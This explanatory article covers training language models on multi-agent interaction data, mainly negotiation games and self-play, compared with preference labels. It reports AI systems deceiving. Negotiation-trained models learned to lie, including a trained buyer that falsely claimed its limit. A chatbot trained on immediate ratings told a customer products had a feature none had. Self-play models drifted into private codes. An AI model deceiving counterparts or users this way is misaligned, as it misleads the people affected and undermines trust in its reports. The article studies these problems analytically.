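# Multi-agent interaction as training data for aligning language models

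## The terms of post-training and of games

Multi-agent interaction data are records of two or more agents acting in turn or at the same time, where each agent's result depends on what the others do. The agents may bargain, play a game, debate or compete for an audience, and a developer can train a language model on these records. Developers align most language models with preference data, in which a person or a model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt.

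Suppose a user asks a model for a short email declining a wedding invitation. The model writes two versions, a rater prefers the second, and the record contains the prompt, both versions and the choice. Now suppose two models haggle over a used bicycle. The seller is instructed not to go below 40 dollars and the buyer not to go above 60, and neither knows the other's limit. After six messages they settle on 55 dollars, which is 15 dollars better than the seller's limit and 5 better than the buyer's. Nobody rated any of the messages. The seller's opening demand of 70 dollars worked because this buyer made a counter-offer, but another buyer might have walked away.

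### From demonstrations to rewards

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text, and it is meant to make the model useful, safe and capable. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in a given situation.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People, or a stronger model, write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each next token (a word or a piece of one) in those answers. This is the same objective as in pre-training, on a much smaller and better dataset (Patel, 2025, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they turned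 GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions.

Demonstrations are slow to write, and a model that only copies them doesn't learn which of its own answers are bad. Judging answers is often easier than writing them, so the later steps train the policy on judgments of answers a model has produced.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. A penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts. Their labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those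 of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Getting from choices to scores takes a formula, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and sets the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b at

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, unlike a profit of 15 dollars.

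*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) keeps this procedure but replaces some or all of the human raters with a language model. The method dates back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), where a model judged answers against a written list of principles, without human labels for harm.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model. It uses the policy itself to score answer y to prompt x, as β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). This is the log of how many times likelier the answer is under the policy π than under the starting model π_ref, multiplied by a constant β. Using this score in the Bradley–Terry formula lets training work directly on the recorded pairs. Each update pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and pushes harder when the scores still rank the pair wrongly.

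*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) takes the reward from a program, such as a unit test for code or an exact match with a known answer. *Tülu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, introduced the name. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on such training, Verma (2026) writes that RLVR uses a program in place of the learned judge that preference tuning uses to teach taste.

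*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy produces several answers to the same prompt, and the method compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect; with GRPO the group average does that job. The result is the *advantage*:

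advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the policy answers a maths question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training applies each answer's advantage to every token in it. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

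The exact values depend on conventions, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by n − 1 inside the standard deviation, as statisticians do for a sample, turns the same rewards into +1.5 and −0.5. Patel presents a variant, Dr. GRPO, that skips the division by the standard deviation and gives +0.75 and −0.25. The order of the answers stays the same, but the size of each group's effect on the policy changes.

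RLHF, RLAIF and RLVR differ in where the reward comes from, while DPO and GRPO are procedures for turning a verdict into an update, and developers combine them. *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO on a learned reward model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a now-common pairing, GRPO with a checker that gives a reward of +1 or −1. The reasoning version of *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models, went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order and improved at each stage. For the 7-billion-parameter version, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 200,000 pairs for the DPO stage and about 105,000 prompts for the reinforcement-learning stage.

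### Games over several turns

In game theory a *game* is any situation in which each participant's result depends on what the others do, so haggling over a bicycle qualifies. A game over several turns has a state, which changes as play goes on. At each turn every player whose move it is observes some or all of the state and chooses an action. The rules then produce the next state and pay each player a reward, which may be zero. Player i's payoff for the whole game is the sum of its rewards:

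R_i = r_i(1) + r_i(2) + … + r_i(T).

Because every player's actions affect later states, R_i depends on all the players' policies. Researchers call this setup a Markov game, or stochastic game. In the bicycle example, the state is the conversation so far plus the two private limits, an action is a message, and every reward is zero until the players agree or break off talks. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of observations, messages, actions and payoffs in one episode.

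Games differ in how the players' payoffs relate. In a *zero-sum* game, such as chess, one side gains exactly what the other loses. In a fully *cooperative* game, all players get the same payoff, so the only difficulty is coordination. Games in between are *mixed-motive*, such as the bicycle sale. At a price p, the seller gains p − 40 and the buyer gains 60 − p, which always adds up to 20. Without a deal both get nothing, so both prefer any price between 40 and 60 to no deal, but the seller wants a higher price and the buyer a lower one.

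An *equilibrium* (strictly, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of policies, one per player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors both players choose each sign a third of the time. The definition carries no promise that the outcome is a good one, and the prisoner's dilemma is the standard demonstration. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

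| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row does better by defecting either way, and the same holds for Column, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Each player then gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. A *social dilemma* is a game like this one, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

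Repetition can change the answer, because a player can respond to what the other did before. Suppose that after each round another one follows with probability d, and that Column cooperates until Row defects, then defects for good. If Row always cooperates, it can expect 3 / (1 − d) in total. If Row defects at once, it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + d / (1 − d). Cooperation does at least as well when d is one half or more, so two players who both follow Column's strategy are then in equilibrium and cooperate throughout.

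But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however long the game lasts. And if both know which round is the last, the argument for defecting in a one-round game applies to that round, then to the round before it, and so on back to the first. Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee that a pair of learning agents will find it.

*Self-play* is training in which the model's partner or opponent is a copy or an earlier version of itself. *SPADE* (2026) traces the idea from TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program, through later systems for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. For language models, *Search Self-play* (2025) describes one model taking different roles and learning from outcomes that the game's rules determine. Self-play is attractive because the opponent improves along with the model and nobody has to supply human games. In a two-player zero-sum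 game, an equilibrium policy is also guaranteed at least its equilibrium payoff on average against any opponent, including one absent from training. Mixed-motive games offer no such general guarantee, because a policy that does well with its own copy may rely on conventions that other partners don't share.

The term "self-play" is also used more loosely. *SPADE* lists SPIN as a self-play method, but SPIN trains a model to distinguish its own outputs from human demonstrations. No second player responds to the first one's moves, so SPIN produces no interaction data in the sense used here.

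### From a record of play to a training signal

There are three ways to train on episodes: imitate the ones that went well, turn better and worse ones into preference pairs, or reinforce each player's moves by its payoff. *DeepSeekMath* describes all three types of method with one formula, though for single answers to maths questions. Each update changes the log-probability of the tokens in some text in proportion to a coefficient, and the methods differ in where the text comes from and how they set the coefficient. In a game, the text is the policy's own messages, and the other player's messages are only context.

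Imitation is the simplest method. The developer lets the models play many episodes, keeps the good ones and runs SFT on them, so the coefficient is 1 for a kept episode and 0 for the rest. Patel, who discusses the single-answer version as rejection sampling, lists two drawbacks. Discarded samples carry no penalty, even when they repeat the same mistake, and repeated rounds of tuning on the top-scoring samples can narrow the model to the kinds of output that score well. With two players, the developer must also decide what counts as a good episode, since a sale at 55 dollars went better for the seller than for the buyer.

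Preference pairs allow training to use bad episodes. Two bargaining episodes start from the same instructions, and one ends better than the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raises the probability of the messages in the better episode and lowers the probability of those in the worse one. The outcome replaces a rater's judgment, but it ranks only whole episodes, and a worse episode may contain several good moves.

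Both approaches often use stored episodes, which become less useful as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* compared imitating filtered samples from the starting model with imitating filtered samples from the current policy. The two did about equally well at first, but fresh samples did clearly better later, once the policy had moved away from its starting point. In a game, the opponent may be changing too, so stored episodes would probably become outdated even faster, but this experiment had no opponent and didn't test that.

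Reinforcement by payoff weights each player's messages by that player's own advantage. When a program can apply the rules, the payoff can be computed without a learned judge, though a debate still needs one. *GameSmith* (2026), a method that trains models on machine-written zero-sum games, relies on this to prevent the model that writes the games from manipulating who wins them.

Suppose the bicycle models haggle four times from the same start, and GRPO handles each role as its own group of four:

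| Outcome | Seller's payoff | Seller's advantage | Buyer's payoff | Buyer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at 55 | 15 | +1.34 | 5 | −0.45 |
| Deal at 45 | 5 | −0.45 | 15 | +1.34 |
| Deal at 50 | 10 | +0.45 | 10 | +0.45 |
| No deal | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.34 |

Training on the deal at 55 makes the seller's messages more likely and the buyer's less likely, even though they come from the same conversation. Training on the breakdown makes both players' messages less likely. If the developer instead rewards each player with the joint gain, all three deals get a reward of 20 and the breakdown gets 0, so the advantages become +0.58 for every deal and −1.73 for the breakdown. Training then pushes the models to close at any price, including one below the seller's limit.

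## How a record of interaction differs from a preference label

Before training on the bicycle sale, the developer had to decide whose gain to reward. With preference data, the rater has already made a similar decision by picking an answer. Most other differences between the two kinds of record arise because an interaction involves a partner.

| | Preference label | Record of interaction |
|---|---|---|
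| **Who produces the data** | A policy writes the answers and a rater compares them | Two or more agents act on each other, and the rules or a judge supply the score |
| **What gets a score** | An answer | The outcome of an episode |
| **Does the score depend on the partner?** | No, there is no partner | Yes |
| **Do the data go stale as the partner learns?** | No, though reward models fitted to them can go stale as the policy changes | Yes |
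| **How many turns share one score** | Usually one | All of a player's turns in the episode |
| **Whose interest the score expresses** | The rater's judgment, usually on behalf of a user or developer | The player's own, as the game's designer defined it |

A person or a model must judge every comparison in preference data. Collecting interaction data instead requires a partner for the model and a set of rules, though some games also need a judge.

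A preference label rates the text of an answer, while a payoff measures the result of using that text with a particular partner. A record of a buyer who paid too much is therefore a poor guide to future sales once buyers have learned to be careful.

Labels have a milder version of this problem. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) shows that a reward model's best-fitting scores depend on which policy generated the answers that raters compared. A developer may have to refit the reward model as the policy changes, but the recorded choice between two texts remains valid.

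All of a player's messages in an episode share one payoff, and working out which message led to it is a separate research problem. Preference labels differ from this in degree, since raters can also compare full trajectories, as Munos and colleagues point out. When a rater picks the better of two long conversations, someone still has to work out which message made it better.

The last row of the table matters most for alignment. A rater usually has no stake in the exchange, whereas a payoff belongs to one of the players. The seller's payoff of 15 dollars does not reflect the buyer's view of the deal unless the designer includes that view in the payoff.

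### A seller who can lie

In an invented example, a seller has an item that cost 40 dollars. If the seller describes it truthfully, the buyer pays 60 and the seller makes 20. If the seller falsely claims to have a rival offer, the buyer either believes it and pays 80, so the seller makes 40, or sees through it and walks away. Raters who compare the two messages prefer the truthful one 70% of the time.

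Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the raters' choices fix the gap between the two scores at ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in favour of the truth. When a model is trained on payoffs instead, the gap depends on the probability q that the buyer believes the lie. The lie earns 40q on average, which is more than the 20 from telling the truth when q is above 0.5.

| Chance q that the buyer believes the lie | Average profit from the lie | Lie's advantage over the truth, in dollars | Truth's lead in the raters' scores |
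|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 | −8 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 28 | +8 | 0.85 |

Payoff training teaches the seller to tell the truth when buyers are sceptical and to lie when they are gullible. If the buyer is learning too, the training signal can reverse within one training run. Buyers learn to doubt a seller that lies often, so q falls below 0.5 and telling the truth starts to earn the seller more than lying.

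The example makes labels look better than they are, because it assumes that most raters know or suspect that the rival offer is false. Raters who see only the transcript might admire the bargaining as skilful.

### What outcomes add

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when raters judge advice before they see its results. They built a simulated marketplace in which a chatbot advised a customer on three products. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and rated the service. Its choices between pairs of conversations became training data for smaller models.

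The experimenters also scored the customer's actual outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When the rating came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while this score fell below zero. In one case, the trained chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when none did.

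Liang and colleagues then let the simulated customer choose a product and showed the rater how the purchase turned out before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and the customer's real benefit now rose together. The models trained this way also did better in a study with human participants.

So labels can also reward a lie if the rater believes it. The experiment also shows that labels, like payoffs, can reflect consequences if a developer waits to collect them until the consequences are visible. This required adding a customer who acts on the advice, so the method combines another party's action, as in interaction data, with a rater's judgment.

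Reciprocity is harder to capture in a label on a single answer. Suppose the bicycle seller lowers the price from 70 to 65 and the buyer responds by raising the offer from 45 to 52. Whether the seller's concession was wise depends on the buyer's response, which a rater who sees only the seller's message has to guess.

Reputation needs an even longer record. Let the invented seller meet the same buyer repeatedly, with probability d of another sale after each one, and let a buyer who catches a lie leave for good. A seller who always tells the truth can expect 20 / (1 − d) in total, and one who always lies can expect 40q / (1 − dq). The truth earns more when

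q < 1 / (2 − d).

For a single sale, d is 0 and the threshold is 0.5. With a 90% chance of another sale, the threshold rises to 0.91, so honesty earns more with all but the most gullible buyers. A model can learn this from the training data only if an episode spans several sales and the buyer can recognize the seller. It can't if a developer splits the same history into single sales, each with its own payoff.

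### Winning and behaving well

Even in the repeated game, lying yields a higher payoff than honesty once q exceeds 0.91. A payoff measures how well a player did under the rules, and the rules of this game don't penalize deception. A policy can learn to lie without being rewarded for lying as such, and models trained to negotiate have learned to deceive. A developer who wants honesty regardless of its effect on the payoff has to introduce that norm from a source other than the payoffs.

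It can come in through the reward. A fine of more than 20 dollars for a false claim makes telling the truth the better choice at every q, because lying never earns the seller more than 20 dollars extra. But to charge the fine, the program has to recognize a false claim. That is easy if the game stores rival offers as data and the seller has to quote a figure, but much harder if the seller writes that someone else "may be interested".

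Rewarding the joint gain is less direct. Suppose the item is worth 90 dollars to the buyer, so any deal creates a gain of 50. The truthful message always produces that gain, while the lie produces 50q on average, where q is the share of buyers who believe it. The joint reward is therefore higher for the truthful message as long as some buyers see through the lie. If every buyer believes the lie, the joint reward is the same for both messages, because the 20 dollars that the buyer loses go to the seller.

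A judge can read the transcript and mark down deceptive messages, including vague ones. The score then depends on the judge's opinion again, and a clever lie could fool the judge. When an audience chooses between rival speakers, its approval is both an opinion and the speakers' payoff.

The developer can also change the game, for instance by letting the buyer phone the supposed rival. That lowers q, and the seller learns that lying fails in this setting. The payoffs from this game can't show whether the seller would stay honest with a buyer who has no phone.

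*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between meeting objectives, respecting human values and following the preferences of particular users. In its example, agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company jointly deliver medical aid after an earthquake. The agents could complete the delivery and still favour one government's citizens over people in greater need. This is a position paper with no experiments, but the example shows why full agreement among the players isn't enough, because the people waiting for aid aren't among them.

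The advantage of a preference label over a payoff computed from the final price is that a rater can object to how a player won. Labels are still not a reliable source of norms, since raters in the simulated marketplace approved of advice that harmed the customer.

### What play reveals about preferences

In these examples the designer knows the payoffs. A developer might instead want to infer what people value from how they bargain, perhaps using records of real negotiations. This is difficult because a move reflects both what the player wants and what the player expects the other side to do.

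Suppose a human seller dislikes lying as much as losing c dollars, and we see her tell the truth. She does so if c is at least 40q − 20, where q is now her own estimate of the chance that the buyer would believe the lie. If she thinks q is 0.8, we can infer that c is at least 12. If she thinks q is 0.3, even a seller with no scruples would have told the truth, so we learn nothing about c.

Economists who study laboratory bargaining know that they cannot separate a player's decision rule from the player's beliefs by observing behaviour alone. Manski (2002), in *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games*, studied this problem in games where one player proposes and the other responds. Castillo, Cross and Freer cite his work for this point in *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*.

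Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that players' beliefs are correct. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* objects that this amounts to assuming the subjects already know what the researcher is trying to find out. The paper proposes a method that drops the assumption but gives only bounds on how common each type of decision maker is.

The assumption also fits the evidence badly. *S Equilibrium* (2023) reports that players' average belief differed from their average behavior in all thirteen laboratory games it covers. Players chose the best reply to their own stated beliefs only 63.8% of the time. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a study outside the laboratory that found biased beliefs at Burger King. Assuming that those beliefs were unbiased led to a substantial underestimate of the effect of competition.

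Castillo and colleagues show how much can be inferred about preferences from weaker assumptions. In their ultimatum games, a proposer offers a split and the responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The responder faces no uncertainty, so accepting or rejecting reveals a preference directly. For proposers, the researchers assume, roughly, that people like a change that raises everyone's payoff if their own rises at least as much as anyone else's, and that proposers expect responders to feel the same way. A proposer's offers across many games should then fit a single consistent ranking.

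The offers of 69 of the 83 subjects were consistent with the assumed kind of preference, and nine of the remaining 14 subjects deviated only by tiny amounts. As responders, 54 of the 83 were fully consistent with it. This is encouraging, but the test shows only that some ranking of the assumed kind could explain the offers, and many different rankings may pass.

The same ambiguity appears in larger games. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) notes that several payoff functions can fit the same equilibrium play, even if the researcher observes that play perfectly, and it estimates the whole set of candidates. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) derives a condition under which only one payoff matrix fits. Its result covers zero-sum games in which payoffs follow an assumed linear form and players choose moves at random, favoring better ones. *Blind Inverse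 Game Theory* (2025) estimates how rational the players are along with their rewards.

Watching players face different partners helps. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, consider a firm whose profit may or may not depend on whether a rival enters the market. If the rival always enters with the same probability, the researcher sees only an average over its two actions, and both kinds of profit can produce the same behaviour. In general, a game with M states, in which K independent features of the rival's action matter, requires at least

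(M·K − 1) / (M − 1), rounded up,

different rival policies. For two states and two features, that is three.

The count is a minimum. Rivals that enter 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time satisfy it but provide almost no information. With a single rival, a tenth of the variation requires about a hundred times as much data. For example, in Liu and Lin's data on American Airlines and Southwest, Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarters, so they had little chance to observe American without it. Even their best estimate of a payoff difference that depends on Southwest had an interval almost six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour.

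We could therefore learn how reluctant the human seller is to lie by watching her with buyers whom she knows to be more or less gullible. The value of q at which she starts to lie determines c, her reluctance. If she switches at 0.8, c is 12. Records of a model playing against its own copy would be poor evidence for this, because the partner hardly varies.

### Self-play methods that compare single answers

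Several well-known alignment methods use the vocabulary of games but train on preference data. *SPADE* groups SPIN with game-playing systems, and the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) similarly places it under interaction-based generation, beside debate and models that chat with themselves.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-play fine-tuning (SPIN). The method starts with a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning and reuses the human-written answers from that stage. The model answers the same prompts, and training teaches it to prefer the human answers to its own. The updated model then writes the rejected answers for the next round.

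In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe SPIN's data as synthetic preference pairs in which the human answer is the winner. In one example, the question is how most commuters travel in Southampton. The preferred answer acknowledges having no current data and then names buses, while the rejected one gives percentages for cars and public transport.

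With 50,000 prompts, Chen and colleagues used SPIN to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a set of benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. But SPIN's goal is only to make the model's answers indistinguishable from the human answers. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), which proposes a successor to SPIN, also found that SPIN can leave the human answers less probable than the model's own, even when its training score ranks the human answers higher.

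Nash learning from human feedback can more accurately be described as a game. Munos and colleagues train a preference model that takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. When two policies each produce an answer, the first policy's payoff is that probability and the second's is the remainder. The method looks for an equilibrium of this game.

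A group's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose people choose between answers A, B and C. A third of them prefer B to A, another third prefer A to C, and the last third prefer C to B. Each group is indifferent between the other pairs and picks at random. B then beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each two times in three. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these preferences. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, a policy trained on such scores gives answer A every time, whereas the equilibrium policy gives all three about equally often.

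Self-play preference optimization (SPPO), from Wu and colleagues, approximates this equilibrium in rounds. The current policy writes several answers to a prompt, and a small preference model estimates each answer's chance of beating the policy's typical answer. Training then aims to change the log-probability of an answer by

η · (win rate − 0.5),

where the constant η sets the size of the step. An answer that wins half the time keeps its probability, and one that wins 80% of the time gains 0.3η. Using 60,000 prompts, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model that won 28.53% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model, after a correction for answer length.

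According to *RSPO* (2025), most self-play alignment methods try to solve this same game. *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts SPPO's preference margin for how similar the winning and losing answers are in meaning, but still needs a winner and a loser. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows mathematically that SPPO imitates its preference model, which supplies its information about good answers.

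All this is still preference data, because each record consists of a prompt, some answers and a verdict, and doesn't show what anyone did after reading an answer. One could reasonably object that the players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma don't reply to each other either, and that an answer's win rate in SPPO depends on its opponent and goes stale as the opponent improves, as a payoff would. But when Column defects in that game, a cooperating Row loses the 3 points it would otherwise have had. When a rival policy writes a better email, the first email is just as useful to the person who asked for it, and only its ranking falls.

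## Negotiation rewarded by the size of the deal

Developers use negotiation games to give models practice in reasoning, to teach them reciprocity and to reconcile the values of different personas. In the work described here, the reward is what the model gains from the deal.

### Early work with human dialogues

The approach predates today's large language models. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues introduced Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players discuss how to divide a few books, hats and balls, and collected dialogues between people playing it. They trained neural networks on these dialogues and also had the networks bargain with copies of themselves, reinforcing whatever led to a higher score.

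Self-play can make such networks drift away from language that people understand. The score depends only on the final division, so a private code that both copies understand scores as well as plain English. Lewis and colleagues limited the drift by alternating self-play with further imitation of the human dialogues. They also found that self-play increased lying, as Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) recount in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*.

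Five years later, Cicero reached human-level performance in Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players negotiate plans and alliances. Its training also relied on logged games between people. Models of human play trained on these games kept the agent close to how people talk and act.

### One game with three objectives

Liao and colleagues returned to Deal or No Deal with GPT-3.5, which could already write fluent English. Each player has private point values for the items and can score at most 10. After talking, both players privately submit the items they claim. If the combined claims exactly match the available items, each player scores the total value of its items. Otherwise, both score zero.

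One number turns this game into three. If a deal is worth X points to one player and Y to the other, the first player's reward is

X + λY,

and the second player's is Y + λX. Suppose a deal is worth 7 points to the first player and 4 to the second:

| λ | Type of game | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mixed-motive | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | Cooperative | 11 | 11 |
| −1 | Strictly competitive | 3 | −3 |

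In the strictly competitive version, the second player would do better to refuse the deal and take zero. Whenever a deal favours one side, the other side would do better to refuse it, so two skilled players would have no reason to reach a deal.

The training method was filtered behaviour cloning, which means imitating the episodes that went well. Two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games, and each game produced one record from each player's point of view. The researchers kept the records with above-average scores, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process up to ten times. Because they filtered the two players' records separately, a lopsided deal can add the winner's side of the conversation to the training data and leave out the loser's.

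Scores rose steeply, and most of the gain carried over to games against people recruited online:

| Game and partner | Average score before | Best average after |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-motive, own copy | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Mixed-motive, people | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative, own copy | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative, people | 4.6 | 11.6 |

For comparison, GPT-4 without any training on the game averaged 4.3 and 8.8 when it played its own copy.

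Most of this improvement came from reaching agreement more often. Before training, only 6.8% of games between copies ended in a valid agreement, because GPT-3.5 invented items, forgot its own point values and submitted claims that didn't fit together. After training, 96.4% of the mixed-motive games and 91.0% of the cooperative ones did. In mixed-motive games with people, Liao and colleagues found that later versions made more deals but not better ones. The correlation between the number of training rounds and the score was 0.29 across all games, but −0.04 among those that ended in agreement.

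A comparison with human data fits the explanation that the model mainly needed to learn the rules and the format, since a few hundred examples of competent play would be enough for that. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 300 of the dialogues from 2017 raised its mixed-motive score against people to 4.8, about as high as self-play alone had. Two rounds of self-play then raised it to 5.7.

The trained models also made fewer false or contradictory statements. In the mixed-motive game, GPT-4 annotated 27% of messages as inconsistent before training and 6% afterwards. In the cooperative game, the rate fell from 24% to 4%. Liao and colleagues contrast this with the increase in lying in 2017 and suggest that sending mostly honest messages is a reasonable strategy even when interests partly conflict.

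The measure is too broad to settle that, because it counts lies about an item's value together with impossible proposals and claims that contradict what the players had just agreed. GPT-3.5 started out making many plain mistakes, so the total could have fallen even if self-serving lies had become more common.

Training failed under the strictly competitive objective. Few games produced a positive score, so the researchers also kept games that had ended in agreement with a score of zero. The model learned to submit the items its opponent should receive instead of its own. Two copies that both made this mistake still submitted matching claims, so agreement between copies rose. But people did not share this convention, and about 95% of games in a preliminary test with them ended without a deal.

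### Profit as a verifiable reward

By 2026, models could follow the rules of a negotiation without special training, so training could focus more on how to bargain. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer that started as Qwen3-30B, an open 30-billion-parameter model. The seller was a copy of the same model that received no further training. The buyer and seller haggled over 802 products from a dataset of Amazon prices, with another 128 held back for testing.

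The buyer has a private budget B and the seller a private cost C. If they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

(B − P) / |B − C|,

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Paying the whole budget earns 0 and paying exactly the seller's cost earns 1. A negotiation that breaks down also earns 0, while an offer above the budget or a badly formatted reply earns −1 and ends the episode. In some episodes the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget, so the best the buyer can do is leave without a deal.

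In one test case, the buyer had 56 dollars to spend on a cologne that cost the seller 23.24. The untrained model opened at 50 dollars, announced on its next turn that 56 was its maximum, and paid it, for a reward of 0. The trained model opened at 10 and settled at 30, for a reward of 0.79.

Training used GRPO, with 64 products per update and eight negotiations per product. Liu and colleagues describe four phases over 60 updates:

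- In updates 0 to 12, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers.
- In updates 12 to 20, it opened so low that sellers often refused to deal, and its average reward stopped rising.
- In updates 20 to 30, it raised its opening offers slightly and closed more deals.
- In updates 30 to 60, its opening offers fell again, but about 90% of the negotiations in which a deal was possible still succeeded.

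Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to the buyer becoming more persuasive, because conversations grew longer while the deal rate held steady. A buyer could produce the same pattern if it had only learned how far this seller would lower its price and how slowly to raise its own offers. The messages in the published example are short and contain little argument.

On the test products, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.766, up from 0.013 before training. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, earned 0.342, and GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting earned 0.402. The claim in the paper's conclusion that the trained buyer more than doubled the reward of frontier models is true for Kimi K2, but the buyer earned slightly less than double GPT-5.4's reward on this test.

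In the main test, the buyer faced the same seller model it had trained against. When GPT-5.4 played the seller instead, the trained buyer's reward dropped to 0.408. That was still more than twice the 0.182 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against the same seller, so the skill transfers to an unfamiliar partner. However, the trained buyer closed fewer deals there, 75.0% against 91.4%.

In another test, Liu and colleagues instructed the seller to beg for a higher price. The trained buyer earned 0.695 and GPT-5.4 earned 0.380. They attribute the weaker results of general-purpose models to "artificial empathy", but their figures give little support for this. GPT-5.4 also bargained less hard than the trained buyer with a neutral seller, earning 0.402. Begging therefore reduced its earnings by only 0.022, compared with 0.071 for the trained buyer.

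The study measured prices, agreements and broken rules, but not honesty. In the cologne example, the untrained buyer told the truth about its budget and gained nothing. The trained buyer offered 30 dollars and said it could "go no higher", though its budget was 26 dollars more than that. But the untrained seller in the same conversation similarly said it couldn't go below 30 dollars, though its cost was 23.24. We can't tell from one transcript whether training made such claims more frequent.

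### One seller and several buyers

A seller with several possible customers also has to find the one who will pay the most. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to this situation. The seller, again based on Qwen3-30B, negotiated with three buyers in separate conversations. It could send seven messages in total and no more than three to any one buyer. The buyers were fixed copies of the bargainer from the earlier study, so the seller practised against opponents already trained to hold out for a low price.

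One buyer had a budget of 40 to 55% of the list price, another 65 to 80%, and the third 100 to 115%. All three opened with bids of 25 to 30% of the list price, so the seller could learn almost nothing about a buyer's budget from the first bid. The seller's reward for a sale was its profit divided by the profit from selling at the list price, capped at 1. The seller received 0 if there was no sale and −1 if it broke a rule, such as by offering to sell below cost.

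The seller first learned to stop selling at a loss. It then closed more deals, though at prices barely above cost. Its profit per sale rose only after about 30 of the 72 updates, and over the same period it became much better at choosing the buyer with the largest budget.

On the test products, it earned an average of 0.580, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort. It sold in 82.8% of episodes, and 99.5% of those sales went to the richest buyer. GPT-5.1 wrote to more buyers on average but sold to the richest only 38.2% of the time.

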